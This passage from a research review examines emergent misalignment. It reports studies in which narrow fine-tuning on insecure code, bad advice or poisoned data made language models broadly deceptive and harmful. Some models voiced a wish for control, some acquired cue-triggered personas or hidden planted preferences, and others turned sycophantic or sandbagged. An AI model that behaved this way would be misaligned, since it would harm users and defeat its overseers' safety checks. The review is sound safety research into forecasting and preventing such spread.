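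A single toxic persona doesn't explain all of the broad effects. Adding the toxic feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did. Models trained on insecure code tended to mention wanting control, and those trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. A rival view is that spread depends mainly on how close the test requests are to the training examples, with no need for a persona.

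### Safety training makes little difference

The loss of earlier safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because it also occurred in a model without that training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, on wrong answers. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Afterward, it was about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version was after the same fine-tuning.

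So the bad characters and the links between their traits don't depend on safety training. This is mildly encouraging for developers, because a helpful-only model may also have good characters that training could strengthen, as Del Pinal and colleagues suspected when they compared constitutions.

Safety training did matter in reinforcement learning, where the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model has more influence when it generates its own training answers, as it does in reinforcement learning.

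Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit a loss of safety training better than the strengthening of a worse character. Across their models, those that were better aligned at the start worsened more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of -0.60. They caution that these models might be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Fine-tuning could also both weaken the careful assistant and strengthen a worse character.

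### Why the general lesson is easier

A model trained to give bad medical advice usually becomes harmful elsewhere too, although it could learn to give the bad advice alone. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team found that general misalignment is much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model lowers the loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances raise the loss only a little.

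A simple example shows how a general solution can be more efficient. Suppose two numbers describe each request. The first is 2 for every request for advice, and the second is 1 for medical requests and 0 for others. The model's tendency to give bad advice is a weighted sum of the two, and training on bad medical advice pushes that sum to 1 for medical requests:

| Solution | Weights | Tendency on medical requests | Tendency on other requests | Size of the change |
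| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly general | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The size of a solution is the length of its weight vector, which is √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45 for the general one. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the general one is less than half as large. Gradient training that starts from zero finds the general solution because every step moves the weights in proportion to the medical example, (2, 1). No training example penalizes the model for changing its responses to other requests.

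Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning rate schedule could produce a narrow solution. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with five schedules and looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere. The apparent differences in alignment shrank as they asked more test questions, and no run clearly met that standard. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that a narrow solution won't arise by chance.

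Adding good examples from other fields should force the model to find the narrow solution. In the example, good non-medical advice rules out the weights (0.4, 0.2). Dubiński and colleagues tried this by mixing the insecure code with helpful, harmless chats. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when they asked it to answer in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. The model had learned when to misbehave, so a test without the right cue would have missed the problem. When it did misbehave, it still did so broadly, in ways ranging from deception to extreme views.

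Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at intervals during training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before its general behaviour differed significantly from that of a copy trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe version had on average 93% of the skill. This seems to conflict with the idea that the general lesson is easier, since an easier lesson should appear at least as early as the skill. The model's character may shift gradually from the start but have to shift a long way before its answers change. The experiment doesn't test this, but stopping training early would be a simple precaution either way.

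### Some models and harms are barely affected

Emergent misalignment is less widespread than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code in two runs each, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Three others did in one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters each.

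Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size, though their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. Their measure is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

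shift = (rate after - rate before) / (1 - rate before)

A rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For five of the models, the average shifts in four of the behaviours were:

| Model | Deception | Discrimination | Dangerous content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
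| Qwen3 32B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deception rose in every model, though it was already common before training, at 46% to 70%. Help with weapons of mass destruction hardly rose except in Ministral, which also lost some general ability. Qwen3.8 barely changed, perhaps because the LoRA add-on left the attention-like parts of 48 of its 64 layers untouched.

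The small shift for weapons suggests that emergent misalignment differs from what harm taxonomies cover. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and tested it on StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests. They saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT and concluded that emergent misalignment mainly makes models answer harmless questions harmfully. The shifts in dangerous content for Ministral and Llama show that refusals can also weaken. But a model can become malicious in conversation and still refuse requests for nerve agents, so the spread of harmful answers to harmless questions is a poor predictor of whether refusals will weaken, and vice versa.

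### Changing the topic or changing the task

Most tests of emergent misalignment change the topic and the type of request at the same time. In May 2026, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied the two separately in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three topics, which they call domains (medicine, finance and sport), with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 prompts, with both good and bad answers. They fine-tuned a model on the bad answers from one combination at a time and tested it on all 12.

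Misalignment spread easily to new topics but usually fell sharply when the task changed. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was generally also a bad tutor in finance and sport, but was less harmful when it wrote summaries. The training task also affected the overall rate of misalignment. In Olmo 3 7B, the average rate across all 12 combinations of topic and task ranged from 24% after training on summaries to 63% after training on tutoring, but it was between 46% and 48% whichever topic the training used.

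The labels aren't a perfect guide. In a related experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a Qwen3 14B model to match the word probabilities of a second copy that they had misaligned on medical tutoring. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring prompts, 75% of medical advice prompts, 45% of finance tutoring prompts and 26% of sports summary prompts. Misalignment fell when the topic changed, but not when the task changed from tutoring to advice. Askin and colleagues suggest that advice and tutoring transfer well to each other because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

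Some of the drop between tasks probably comes from the test prompts. A request to summarize a mathematics passage leaves little room for an answer that is both harmful and coherent, unlike a question about a risky investment. Prompts that an AI judge rated as leaving more room for such answers produced more misalignment.

To avoid this problem, Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols. A domain determined which items appeared and in what order, and a task was a rule for choosing the answer, such as "give the last item". Every task had two valid answers. They first trained the model to give one of them in every domain and task, then switched it to the other in a single domain and task for just ten steps. They measured how much more often the second answer appeared in all five domains:

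| Test task (first or second answer) | Rise in the second answer, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Unrepeated or repeated item (the task they switched) | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent item | 59 to 78 |
| First and last items, or middle item | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority item | About 0 |

The switch carried over almost fully to a domain that shared practically nothing with the training domain. Neither answer was harmful, so the pattern seems to reflect how such models learn in general. Safety training might spread the same way, but the model was tiny and had no characters to imitate.

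### Are harm categories topics or tasks?

Safety training on a few harm categories should spread to most of the others if the categories behave like topics, but developers should expect large gaps in coverage if they behave like tasks.

Existing taxonomies mix the topic of a request with its form, such as instructions or an article. Requests for help with drugs, explosives and burglary differ mainly in topic, since all are usually for instructions. Misinformation requests are often for a persuasive article, cybercrime requests for a program, and harassment requests for a message to send to someone. Moving from harassment to misinformation therefore changes the topic and often the form. In Stewart and colleagues' audit of HarmBench, the form of a request predicted models' results almost as well as its topic did.

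Safety training also seems to transfer poorly between some kinds of task. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. This resembles the gap between chats and agents in Claude 4. In both cases, the model had to do a different kind of task, whatever the topic.

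To test directly whether refusal spreads by topic or by form, researchers could label every harmful request by both, then train a helpful-only model to refuse one combination, such as instructions for drug offences. If the model then refused to give instructions for making weapons but still wrote articles promoting drug use, form would matter more than topic. Askin and colleagues' grid has the right design, but it measures how misbehaviour spreads rather than how refusal does.

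### Does safety spread as easily?

Misaligned models can recover quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. They call this recovery "emergent re-alignment."

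Askin and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They took models misaligned on each of the 12 combinations and retrained them on good answers from each combination. Most of this retraining brought misalignment close to zero, whether or not the topic or task matched the original. Recovery hardly depended on the task, even though harm had spread unevenly between tasks.

Some of this recovery may be shallow. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to realign Qwen2.5 14B, and that a second round of risky advice barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Dubiński and colleagues also found traces of misalignment in GPT-4o after training it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. It gave almost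 no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but about 0.4% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string.

Retraining a model on good data from an unrelated field can also leave the original fault in place. Wang and colleagues' model wrote insecure code more often after retraining on health advice than after retraining on secure code. Similarly, in the two-number example, training on good non-medical advice from the weights (0.4, 0.2) reduces the first weight to 0 but leaves the second unchanged. The tendency to give bad medical advice therefore falls only from 1 to 0.2.

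Even complete recovery would be weak evidence that safety training spreads to new kinds of harm. GPT-4o had extensive safety training before it was misaligned, and a short fine-tuning run leaves most of what a model has learned intact. A hundred secure programs contain nothing about suicide or nerve agents, so if the model handles those subjects well afterwards, it must be using what it learned earlier. The new examples only had to undo a recent change, whereas a helpful-only model has no earlier safety training to restore.

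Askin and colleagues suggest this as one reason recovery was easier than corruption in their experiments with pairs of models. Training a misaligned model to match an aligned one restored it almost completely, while training an aligned model to match a misaligned one passed on only part of the misalignment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the misaligned models had an average misalignment rate of 52%, and the models trained to match them reached 30% to 41%, depending on the method.

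When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o, which had no safety training, on harmless text written by people, it suggested suicide to vulnerable users more often than before. This hints that a model without safety training can respond differently to fine-tuning. The text wasn't meant to teach safety, so the result isn't evidence against using real safety examples. Their effects did spread widely when Del Pinal and colleagues trained a helpful-only model on them.

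Researchers could test whether good advice teaches a model new safety or only reverses earlier damage by misaligning a helpful-only model with bad advice and then retraining it on good advice. If the model ended up answering as many harmful requests as it did before the bad advice, the retraining would only have reversed the damage. If it answered clearly fewer, while still answering harmless ones, some safety would have spread from examples that contained no refusals.

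## Forecasting spread from the model's activations

Activations take less compute to collect than gradients, because the developer only has to run the model on a text. Several groups have used activations to forecast where a behaviour will spread. Almost all of them studied emergent misalignment or other unwanted effects of fine-tuning, not the spread of safety.

### Distance from the training examples

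The simplest forecast assumes that training mostly affects prompts that the model represents in much the same way as the training prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Their datasets contained insecure code or bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and they studied 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each one, they took four steps:

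1. Run the original model on the training prompts, record the activations at the end of each prompt, and average them.
2. Run the same model on each test prompt and calculate its distance from that average, as 1 minus the cosine between the two.
3. Fine-tune the model on the bad answers, and have GPT-5.4 score its answer to each test prompt from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).
4. Check whether closer prompts got worse answers.

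A forecast needs only the first two steps. Suppose the training prompts average (4, 3), and two test prompts are at (3, 4) and (0, 5). Their cosines with the average are 0.96 and 0.6, so their distances are 0.04 and 0.4. The first prompt is closer, so it should get the more harmful answer.

The 822 test prompts came from real chatbot conversations. Li and colleagues kept only those that a small model, when told to be evil, had answered harmfully. Across the 12 combinations, the average Spearman correlation (which compares rankings) between distance and harmfulness was -0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation was -0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

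### How good a forecast is it?

A correlation of -0.73 sounds strong, but it describes groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and used each group's average score. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts. If harmfulness is a straight-line function of distance plus random noise, and distance explains a share s of the variation between single prompts, then it explains about

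s / (s + (1 - s)/20)

of the variation between groups of 20. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between groups averaged -0.72, which corresponds to a share of 0.52. That requires an s of only about 0.05, or a correlation of about -0.22 for single prompts. On this rough calculation, distance says little about how the model will answer any one request. It could still be useful for comparing harm categories, which are also groups of requests.

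The published correlations also come from the layer of each model that gave the strongest result, but a forecaster would have to choose the layer before seeing any results. The correlation was negative across many layers, so this choice can't explain the whole effect. A fairer test would be to choose the layer using one dataset and forecast spread on another.

The judge is another source of error. On 200 answers, GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. Random errors would make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Consistent errors could create a false one, for instance if the judge was harsher on the kinds of answers that nearby prompts tend to get.

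The choice of distance measure can matter. When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance instead of the cosine, the correlation changed sign for Gemma 3 trained on insecure code. In that model, straight-line distance mostly reflected the size of the activations, which happened to rise with harmfulness.

Distance also did not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt well. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question produced an average spread of 52 to 74 points between the answer scores for different versions of the same question. The correlation between distance and these changes was between -0.06 and -0.12. Li and colleagues found a direction in the activations that predicted these changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but they had to fit it to the fine-tuned model's scores.

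### What distance leaves out

Distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives the model. Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more room for a harmful answer produce more misalignment. For the three datasets of bad advice, prompts that left more freedom were also closer to the training data. The weak correlation before fine-tuning doesn't rule out this explanation, because a well-behaved model wouldn't give harmful answers even when a prompt leaves room for them. Insecure code is better evidence that distance itself matters, since Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and freedom there.

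The format of the training examples matters as well as their content, so a forecast based only on topic would miss its effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, turning a false rule about who may donate blood into a Python function that applied it. They also rewrote insecure code as bad programming advice. Models trained on the code versions were less misaligned in every comparison, by 52.5% on average.

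The distance calculation also leaves out the answers in the training data. The secure and insecure code datasets contain the same requests, so every test prompt is equally far from both, yet only the insecure answers cause broad misalignment. Distance can therefore help predict where an effect will be strongest, but not whether there will be an effect or whether it will be good or bad.

### Distance or persona?

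Li and colleagues use their results to argue against the persona account, in which bad examples strengthen a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining. They reason that if such a character had replaced the assistant, it should behave badly even far from the training data.

To test this, they told four models to be evil and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. The average correlation between harmfulness and distance was -0.75 after fine-tuning, but only -0.08 with the evil prompt. However, the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models, from +0.69 in Gemma to -0.66 in Olmo, where it was about the same as after fine-tuning. Harmfulness can evidently correlate strongly with distance when a prompt produces the character, too.

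Their other main argument is about directions. Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice share a misalignment direction. In Olmo, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but -0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. They then suppressed each direction in the model trained on bad medical advice:

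| Direction suppressed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.3% |

This is good evidence against a single misalignment direction that works the same way in every model.

A persona doesn't have to be active everywhere, though. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned boredom on a fishing trip. For a question about making a quick buck, the rate rose from zero to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry. They say such models have "conditional personas". A malicious character that became more active near the training context would produce the distance effect that Li and colleagues found.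 An evil prompt might activate the character everywhere, which could explain why the prompt had no consistent effect.

Experimental evidence also suggests that personas have a causal role. Nadaf (2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code. These sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

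Blocking the directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. However, the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so blocking may have prevented the spread only by preventing that learning. The experiment also covered only one model.

Other studies support this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and found single features that could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Three of the five most important heads were in the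 same places in every fine-tuned model it examined. Two models could therefore misbehave through many of the same components even if their misalignment directions differ.

The evidence counts against a uniformly evil character, but not against one whose strength varies with the prompt. The persona account may be too vague to predict that variation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that one version of the account, the persona selection model, doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

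An experiment could separate the explanations by holding the persona constant. Researchers would find its directions in the original model, as Nadaf did, and then fine-tune the model on insecure code without blocking anything. As the model answered test prompts at many distances, they would hold its activations along those directions at the same level for every prompt. If the correlation with distance disappeared, distance must have worked by making the persona more or less active. If nearby prompts still got worse answers, the model must have learned something more local. They would also need to repeat the test with random directions and check that the model could still write coherent answers.

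The outcome would affect which examples a developer should use in safety training. If spread depends on a persona, the developer should choose refusals that strengthen a good character, and their subject may matter less. If spread depends on distance alone, the developer needs examples close to every important kind of harm.

### Predicting scores from test prompts

Zhang and colleagues, whose learning rate schedules had failed to produce narrow misalignment, also tried to predict which questions a misaligned model would answer worst. They took each question's activations before fine-tuning and measured them along 150 random directions:

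input j for question i = (activations of question i · direction j)²

They then used lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little, to predict how harmless the answer would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the regressions explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24.1 for always guessing the average.

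The regression was fitted to scores from a model that had already undergone the harmful fine-tuning. It can estimate how that model will answer further questions, but a developer with a new dataset would have to train a model on it before using the regression. The tests covered only three combinations of model, training data and questions, all with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

Zhang and colleagues also made a prediction without using scores from the fine-tuned model. They found the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' activations varied, and measured how much of each test prompt's activations lay along them. In layer 32, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely fine-tuning's effect on a test prompt's activations matched its effect on the training prompts' activations, compared with about 3% for random directions. The layer 32 result supports the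 idea behind the distance forecast, but the overlap explained only 26% in layer 64, and similar shifts in activations don't necessarily make answers equally harmful.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested safe training examples. They suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow set of them could even reduce safety elsewhere if it taught the model refusals or responses specific to one subject.

### Adding a summary of the data to the model

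Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitated the effect of training by adding a summary of the dataset to the model's activations. The method runs the original model on n training examples and averages the activations at the last token, separately for each layer:

summary = (h1 + h2 + ... + hn) / n

Then it runs the model on test questions, changing the activations in every layer as it goes:

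new activations = old activations + α × summary

The number α sets the strength. The forecast is the share of the resulting answers that show the behaviour of interest. This might work because fine-tuning can have nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the activations (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

Most of the tests used data with a hidden bias. For example, a model told to love pandas wrote continuations of lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists came to prefer pandas as well. Keyword searches found nothing suspicious in such data, and neither did GPT-4o when it read the examples. For Qwen3 14B, the shares of answers that named each favourite were:

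| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. For pandas in Qwen2.5 32B, the forecast was 23.2% and the actual figure was 63.4%, so the method again predicted a rise but underestimated it.

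The choice of strength, α, makes even the successes hard to judge. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, aiming for the strongest expression of the trait that left the model coherent. Because the model is unchanged at α = 0, choosing the strongest expression will hardly ever forecast a fall, such as the one for New York. A genuine forecast would require fixing α in advance.

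They also tried to predict how often Qwen3 14B would give unsafe answers to prompts designed to defeat its safety training. The rate before fine-tuning was 40.8%:

| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless instructions about safety topics | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions about other topics | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

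All four forecasts correctly predicted a rise, but those for the harmless instructions were much too high. For the instructions about safety topics, subtracting the summary at a strength of 2 gave 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. If the summary captured what training would do, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect to adding it.

The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, and it predicted from only four training examples that the preference for Reagan would rise. Wang and colleagues did not test it on refusals. A researcher could do so by adding a summary of harassment requests and their refusals to a helpful-only model, then measuring the harm rate in every other category. This would give a forecast for each cell in the harassment row of the transfer matrix. To set α fairly, the researcher could fit it to one measured cell and keep it fixed for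 the rest.

### Projection onto a persona vector

Chen and colleagues (2025) took a more targeted approach. As *Where is the Mind?* explains, they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and the difference in activations gave a persona vector for that trait. Their forecast, called the projection difference, compares the answers in a training set with the answers the model would have written itself:

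average of (activations for the training answer - activations for the model's own answer) · v

where v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. In a made-up example, if the training answers average 5 along a vector for evil and the model's own answers average 2, the projection difference is 3. Subtracting the model's own answers matters because a dataset full of mildly rude answers would have little effect on a model that was already rude.

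According to *Where is the Mind?*, persona vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. But the projection difference gives only one number for each dataset and trait. It might predict that a dataset will make a model more evil, but not whether the change will affect misinformation more than cybercrime. This limitation is serious because Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

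A change along one persona vector can also affect refusals. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on examples of bad traits while adding the matching persona vector, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait. As a side effect, this mostly made the models safer, but not for Llama with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each condition had only one run. A forecast of sycophancy alone would miss such changes in safety.

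These tests used traits rather than harm categories, so they don't show whether the projection difference can forecast how refusal training spreads. The obvious adaptation would replace the persona vector with a refusal vector. Refusals of harassment and refusals of cybercrime would probably both score high on it, so the score would correctly predict more refusals but not which categories they would occur in. Filling in a row of the transfer matrix would require a separate vector for each held-out category.

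### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference training offers another way to forecast. If a concept is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, the model will probably learn to express it more. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied this idea to Dolci, the post-training dataset used for Olmo 3. Their main method has four steps:

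1. Use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's activations, and group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group the pairs of answers by the concepts that appear in either answer.
3. Within each group of pairs, calculate how much more often a concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.
4. Split the data in half, and keep only the results that point in the same direction in both halves.

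The subtraction in the third step removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences and measured how the concepts in its answers changed. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9). A second version, which starts from types of prompt and predicts how the answers to each type will change, explained only 58%, partly because many of the prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so these figures measure how well the method predicts what a model learns from its training data, not how that learning spreads.

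One forecast concerned behaviour outside the dataset. In some groups of pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, so Bhalla and colleagues expected preference training to weaken refusals. Tests on HarmBench and XSTest confirmed this. Refusals also weakened in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which refused fewer harmless requests as well. Of these activation forecasts, this one comes closest to safety training, but it predicted a loss of safety and did not predict how large the loss would be.

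Removing the examples of a behaviour doesn't always stop it from spreading. The forecast was that Dolci would teach the model to write questionable fan fiction, so Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to remove such examples from the preference data. The model still wrote more of it after training. The researchers suspect that other preference examples strengthened a habit the model had learned during supervised fine-tuning, where such examples were more common. A held-out harm category would raise the same difficulty, because the method counts concepts in the training pairs, none of which would come from that category.

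### Testing distance on refusals

Researchers have tested only one of these ideas, distance, in refusal training, and that study measured over-refusal. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful requests and refusals, then gave it harmless questions. They compared the model's activations for each question with its activations for the refusal triggers, which are harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests. On average, the questions it refused were more similar to the triggers than the ones it answered. They made the comparison after training, so it explains the refusals but doesn't forecast them.

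Del Pinal and colleagues' results would allow a cheap test of a real forecast. From their average harm rates, the recovered shares after training on harassment alone were:

| Held-out category | Recovered share |
| --- | --- |
| General harm | 0.94 |
| Illegal acts | 0.90 |
| Misinformation | 0.78 |
| Cybercrime | 0.74 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 0.67 |

A researcher could run the helpful-only model on the harassment prompts and the HarmBench requests, calculate the average distance to each category, and check whether the distances put the five categories in this order. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. The average should include only the harassment prompts, because half the training examples were ordinary requests, which would pull it away from harassment. The row for illegal acts would be a weaker test, since its shares all lie between about 0.87 and 1.01.

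The test should also include harmless questions. A question about dealing with an annoying co-worker is probably closer to the harassment prompts than a request for a nerve agent is. If distance determines how refusals spread, the model would be more likely to refuse the co-worker question than the nerve agent request.

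## Forecasting spread by reading the training data

Forecasting from activations requires access to the model's internals. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service doesn't have that access, so it can't add a summary of its data to the activations as Wang and colleagues did. But it can read its own training data, or have another language model read it.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well spread can be forecast by reading the training data. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the work on persona vectors.) Each forecast gives the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. The forecasts therefore concern the spread of misbehaviour, not of safety.

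### A benchmark of 5,000 forecasts

Their AlignmentForecastBench has more than 5,000 cases, each a combination of one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failures. The datasets are of three kinds:

| Kind of dataset | Number | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow flaw | 10 | 1,000 examples of one failure in one subject, such as invented medical statistics |
| Clean | 6 | 1,000 checked questions and answers in one subject, such as astronomy |
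| Ordinary | 16 | Examples from two public collections, with flawed examples making up 0% to 50% |

GPT-4o wrote the narrowly flawed answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the intended flaw and that a safety reviewer probably wouldn't notice. A forecaster therefore can't succeed just by looking for openly harmful text.

Chen and colleagues measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions that have exactly one bad answer. In one question, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the bad answer praises the idea. Every model answered each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

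A failure counts as having emerged only if it passes a two-part rule. A statistical test that compares each question with itself must show a rise, at p < 0.05. The average rise must also exceed a floor:

floor = μ + K × σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on the six clean datasets. K is a multiplier set for each model so that the change from clean data exceeds the floor at most 5% of the time. In a made-up example, clean training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The floor is then 1.0 point, so a rise of 0.7 points doesn't count even if it is statistically significant. Without the floor, a rise of half a point could count.

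The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets, and the forecaster trained on none of these models or datasets. This simulates the situation of a developer who has a new model and new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%). The cases are less varied than one might expect from their number, because four of the nine datasets have sycophantic examples, one has examples of deliberately poor coding help (sandbagging), and four have no planted flaw.

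### How to score a probability

Chen and colleagues mainly used two scores. AUROC is another name for AUC, here the chance that a case in which the failure emerged got a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast - outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two cases that emerged, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two that didn't. There are four ways to pair a case that emerged with one that didn't, and the case that emerged has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.225. Halving all four forecasts would keep their order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.331.

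The Brier score also depends on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if failures emerge in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. But a forecaster that gave every case in the test set a 22% chance would be perfectly calibrated and still couldn't tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

### Four inputs and a regression

The best method splits the forecast into four inputs, which is why Chen and colleagues call it the decomposed forecaster:

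- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged across the training cases.
- **Coherence:** how consistently and deliberately the data would teach this particular failure, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Breadth:** the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any of the 16 failures.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the model picks the bad answer before fine-tuning.

The forecaster judges coherence and breadth by reading the data. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, searches for suspicious patterns and writes a report of at most 200 words. For the sycophantic business advice, it reported that almost every answer agreed with the user's premise and that 60% to 70% gave hedged approval to risky or ethically dubious tactics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report, some raw examples and a definition of the failure, and scores the data's coherence. The forecaster averages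 five such scores.

A logistic regression combines the inputs, after converting each to the number of standard deviations above or below its training average:

z = -1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × breadth - 0.50 × coherence - 0.19 × prior tendency

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

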